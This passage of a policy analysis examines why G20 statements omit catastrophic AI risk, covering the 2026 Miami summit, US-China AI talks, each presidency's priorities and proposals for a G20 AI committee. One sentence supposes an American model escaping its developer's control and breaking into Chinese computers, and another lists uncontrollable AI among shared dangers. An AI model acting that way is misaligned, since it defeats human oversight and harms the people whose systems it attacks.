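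China objected to four paragraphs of the statement, on trade disruption and conflict, economic imbalances between countries, and sovereign debt. It did not object to the paragraphs on AI, so its recorded objections do not explain their weak wording. Bailey sent a second Financial Stability Board letter (2026) on 12 October, before the ministers' next meeting in Bangkok, and again highlighted AI among the risks, according to Basar (2026) in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

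### What is known about Miami

As of 5 December 2026, the G20 had not published a text for the Miami summit. Leaders are due to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles there, according to The Star. If they adopt them, the G20's position at the highest level will include a preference for existing rules and national policies.

The draft declaration is at an advanced stage, but members still disagree on some sections, trade in particular, according to Marat Berdyev, the Russian foreign ministry's ambassador for the G20, quoted by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (RIA Novosti) in *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026). He did not mention AI, which may mean that members have settled the AI wording, but his remarks do not establish it. The sherpas will meet once more, from 10 to 12 December, to resolve disputes before the leaders arrive, according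 to Focal News' *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026).

A book of leaders' articles for the summit, published by Global Governance Media, gives some idea of their interests. One theme on its cover is "Supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone". In his article, Xi Jinping calls for "just, equitable" governance of AI. The UK takes over the presidency for 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham's article is titled "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda".

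## Why the G20 has said so little

Five things might explain why the G20's texts leave out catastrophic risk: its broad membership, rivalries among its members, its economic purpose, each presidency's priorities, and the existence of other forums. The explanation based on the presidencies' priorities fits the record best. The need for consensus also matters, because even a host that wanted a detailed text would have had difficulty getting it passed.

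### Breadth of membership

Most G20 members have endorsed a text that mentions catastrophic harm, so the group's breadth alone does not explain why it has said so little. The signatories of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* include 15 of the G20's 19 member countries, as well as the European Union. Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and the African Union are missing, although African Union members Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed individually. A missing name does not show that a government objected, because the list covers only countries represented at the summit. Mexico later supported the more detailed Seoul ministerial statement in 2024.

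The G20's reliance on consensus strengthens the argument. A government that disliked the Bletchley Declaration could decline to endorse it, but in the G20 it could have blocked the passage for everyone. The texts of 2023 and 2024 fit this pattern. The UN General Assembly's resolution on AI, which no member state opposed, was about as general as the G20's texts. The detailed lists of dangers came from the G7, which is small, and from the Seoul summit, where China could decline to sign. If a G20 host had proposed the Seoul text, China might well have blocked it.

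But consensus in the G20 is looser in practice than on paper. *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (Romero and Patrick, 2025) describes how the United States tried to prevent a declaration in Johannesburg. US officials reportedly refused to negotiate in many of the preparatory meetings, and President Trump pressed South Africa and other members not to adopt a text without the United States. South Africa secured a declaration anyway, at the start of the summit. During Trump's first term, the other members often worked around the United States on climate change, as a "G19+1". At Bali in 2022, the leaders recorded their disagreement over the war in Ukraine.

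A host could have used any of these methods to include a sentence on frontier AI. The AI passages in the leaders' declarations from 2023 to 2025 record no such split, which suggests no host pushed the subject far enough to cause one. This isn't proof, because the negotiations are private and a member may have removed stronger wording from a draft.

### Geopolitics

The G20 includes governments on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine. According to Romero and Patrick, G7 governments pressed Indonesia's president, Joko Widodo, to exclude Russia from the Bali summit, and he resisted. The dispute kept the digital ministers from issuing a declaration that year. But it explains little about the following years, because members adopted passages on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025 with Russia still in the group.

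The rivalry between the United States and China is more relevant, since their companies build most frontier AI, but it did not make the subject too sensitive for the two governments to plan talks with each other. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* described the planned talks, on the risks of frontier models, as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

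Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed from the Chinese side. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council wrote of "AI" and expected it "in November".

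The agreement contains few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is not clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. For example, the published wording does not settle whether Washington would have to warn Beijing if an American model escaped its developer's control and began breaking into Chinese computers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued the working groups it set up as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

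Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in every military decision made with AI, and not to let it carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). As Bessent described it, the understanding covers what armed forces do with AI, so it would not stop a company from releasing a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen.

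On the same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which needed careful management. He then rejected regulation, though reports differ on which kind. Hürriyet Daily News's *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would mean international rules. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", which would also cover strict domestic rules. In both versions, he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology and said the United States would not allow it. He named no specific rule in the remarks the pool circulated.

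China's public position is different. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had said a month earlier that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". So both countries publicly accept that AI carries serious risks, but they disagree about whether to make international rules for it.

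Some analysts see more agreement than this. An opinion article, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), argues that governments with very different political systems now worry about the same four dangers: cyber attacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. It also finds similar policies. For example, South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more. This is decent evidence of shared concern, but governments can set similar thresholds without agreeing to a common one.

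In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a means of competing, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Bessent's remarks support her point. When he announced the understanding on military AI, he said that US companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

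Rivalry between the United States and China therefore helps to explain why governments promise so little, in the G20 and elsewhere. It does not explain why the G20 cannot even mention the danger, since the two countries did so together at Bletchley and have since discussed it directly. Direct talks also suit them better, because in the G20 they would have to negotiate each sentence with 19 other members.

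### An economic mandate

In 1999, the G20's founders said they wanted it to promote "stable and sustainable world growth that benefits all" (quoted in Vinjamuri, *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?*). A forum with that purpose will tend to treat AI as a source of productivity, or as a technology that poorer countries need to catch up. The digital ministers who usually take part reinforce this tendency, because they know about broadband, skills and start-ups, while other officials usually handle biological weapons and cyber defence. The leaders also wrote at Bali that the G20 was not the place to resolve security issues.

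The G20's agenda has expanded a great deal, however. Vinjamuri lists climate finance, food security, inequality and critical minerals among the subjects now on it, and members have also dealt with pandemics. The current US presidency has not kept strictly to economics either, despite its promise to return the G20 to its "core mission". In late June 2026, negotiators met in Washington to work on the Miami declaration. Two delegates, speaking anonymously, told the South China Morning Post that the United States wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade" (Igor Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). The White House did not immediately respond.

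If terrorism belongs in a G20 declaration, AI-aided terrorism probably does too. The US government already takes that danger seriously. According to GCSP, Bessent said in May that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

The G20's economic mandate makes growth and development its default subjects, but a host that wants to add another can usually find a reason. There is an economic case for discussing frontier AI risk, as Andrew Bailey showed when he warned finance ministers that frontier AI could undermine confidence in banks. The G7 also began as an economic meeting, in the 1970s, and its members still agreed on a code that covers weapons and self-copying models.

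### The presidency

If the presidency decides what the G20 says about AI, each year's text should resemble the host's wider agenda. The AI texts closely match the priorities of the last five presidencies, as Romero and Patrick describe them.

| Year and host | Main priorities | AI in that year's texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, Indonesia | Development banks and the UN's development goals | Absent from the leaders' declaration |
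| 2023, India | The same, and membership for the African Union | AI for the development goals, with "pro-innovation" regulation |
| 2024, Brazil | Hunger, poverty and reform of international financial institutions | Inequality and access to AI |
| 2025, South Africa | Debt, development finance and inequality | Computing power, training and data for Africa |
| 2026, United States | Growth, deregulation, energy security and technology | Faster adoption and lighter regulation |

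The most informative change came between 2025 and 2026, when the G20's texts moved from building AI capabilities in Africa to the drawbacks of adopting technology too late. The group had almost the same members in both years, and its founding purpose and consensus rule did not change. Russia and China accepted the texts in both years.

The four earlier hosts were all emerging economies, and Romero and Patrick note that no more than two had ever chaired the G20 in a row before. They used the opportunity to raise problems that richer members had long neglected, such as the cost of servicing debt, but did not raise catastrophic risk from AI models built elsewhere. The United States, as host, wanted fewer rules. So no presidency since ChatGPT's release has made catastrophic AI risk a priority.

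The AI summits provide some further evidence that the host's priorities matter. The summits do not need unanimity, so they should have kept discussing catastrophic risk if membership and consensus were the main obstacles. They discussed it under Britain and South Korea, then moved towards access and public benefit under France and India. India's 2026 summit had much the same emphasis as its 2023 G20 presidency. But US policy also changed when Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the change of host may not be the only cause.

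Japan offers a more direct comparison, because it presided over the G20 in 2019 and the G7 in 2023. The G20 endorsed general advice on safety, while the G7 asked developers to test for specific dangers. The G7's smaller size could explain its stronger text, but so could the timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two presidencies, and by 2023 governments knew much more about what general-purpose models could do. Japan might have sought a stronger G20 text too if it had presided over that group in 2023.

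Comparing the G20's New Delhi declaration with the G7's Code of Conduct avoids that problem, because they came out only seven weeks apart. But the two groups had different hosts and different members. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the forum from the effect of the presidency.

Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will be a better test of why the G20 has said so little. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and objected that the Paris statement did too little on national security. Vinjamuri reports that some experts hope Britain can restore continuity after the US presidency. If Britain proposes a passage on catastrophic risk and another member blocks it, the need for consensus will look like the main obstacle. If Britain doesn't propose one, the explanation will lie more in what governments want from the G20. The United States will still be a member and, as the previous host, will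 assist the British presidency.

### Other forums

Governments may also have left catastrophic risk to the AI summits on purpose, although the texts do not describe such an arrangement. It would have been sensible, since the summits brought together specialists and the companies that build frontier models, and the G20 had plenty of other work. But at Bletchley, governments resolved to act on frontier risks "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", including future AI safety summits. If anything, this wording includes the G20, which is an existing forum.

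If the G20 had deliberately left catastrophic AI risk to other forums, its own texts should also show it. Finance ministers routinely refer questions to the Financial Stability Board and welcome its answers, but the digital ministers at Maceió did not mention the work at Bletchley and Seoul. The leaders at Johannesburg came closer by recognising a role for other forums in AI cooperation, but they did not assign catastrophic risk to any of them.

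Events since 2025 also count against the idea of a plan. When the AI summits turned to other subjects, the G20 did not step in. The discussion moved to the UN's scientific panel, US-China talks and the UN Security Council. According to ABC News, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face (which hosts AI models) briefed Security Council ambassadors on AI's risks on 23 September 2026.

A weaker version of the explanation, which requires no agreement among governments, is more plausible. Governments that cared about frontier risk could pursue it elsewhere with fewer reluctant partners, so they had little reason to spend time on it in the G20. This would also explain why Britain, Japan and the United States, which all supported detailed texts on frontier risk in 2023 and 2024, accepted G20 declarations that did not mention it.

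### The case for a larger role

Several researchers think the G20 should do more, and Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi have proposed a G20 coordinating committee on AI. A committee could help because the G20 has no permanent staff and each new host can drop its predecessor's projects.

Alden and Chan (2025), in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, make a fuller argument. They divide existing efforts into two kinds. The United Nations includes everyone but may be slow, while the G7 can agree on more concrete measures but excludes most of the world. They see two risks in leaving matters there:

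- **Fragmentation.** The G7 and China could develop competing systems of rules, which would split technical standards and disrupt the supply of AI products across borders. Alden and Chan read China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation as a possible counterpart to the G7.
- **Hollowness.** The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue could end up with too little money and support to change anything.

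Alden and Chan thought the G20 could reduce both. It includes the G7 countries, China and other large emerging economies, and its members both develop AI and are large markets for it. A company can ignore a rule in a small country more easily than one that applies across most of the world economy. Alden and Chan wanted the leaders in Johannesburg to adopt a separate declaration on AI, with priorities such as safety, transparency and accountability. They also wanted action plans for supporting the new UN bodies, and thought technical organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union could help carry out the commitments.

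Vinjamuri gives another reason to take the G20 seriously. She argues that middle powers can contribute to international order only if they influence the great powers, and the G20 is one of the places where the two groups meet. She does not apply this argument to AI, but it matters for frontier AI because a pandemic or cyber attack that began with an American or Chinese model could harm people in Brazil or Indonesia, whose governments have no direct control over how companies test those models.

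The leaders in Johannesburg did not adopt the declaration that Alden and Chan wanted, and the United States did not attend. Alden and Chan's claim that the G20 is the only platform where the competing blocs meet was too strong, because China and the G7 countries had all signed the Bletchley Declaration and all belong to the United Nations.

Alden and Chan cite the 2008 financial crisis as proof that the G20 can set an ambitious agenda. But the losses in 2008 were already visible, whereas governments would have to act on catastrophic AI risk before the harm occurs. The G20 also had institutions that could carry out its decisions. Romero and Patrick explain that the G20 builds agreement rather than implementing policy itself, and members then act on that agreement at home or through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. No comparable body has authority over frontier AI.

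A coordinating committee would face a more immediate problem. It would be meant to keep work going as the presidency's interests change, but it would depend on each presidency for support, so a committee created by one host could disappear under the next. According to Romero and Patrick, the United States removed all the previous documents from the G20's website on the day it took the site over from South Africa. The United States has also merged working groups and opposed new bodies to oversee AI.

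Smaller steps would be easier to protect. GCSP argues that governments rarely begin with a comprehensive system for a new technology, and that aviation and nuclear safety grew from narrow, practical agreements. For frontier AI, it suggests testing models before release, agreeing on what counts as a serious incident, and reporting such incidents within about 72 hours. G20 members could adopt a common definition without creating an institution or giving up control of their own laws. A common definition might be compatible even with the Carolina Principles, which allow international discussions, but it would need the consent of a US government that opposes anything it regards as stifling AI.
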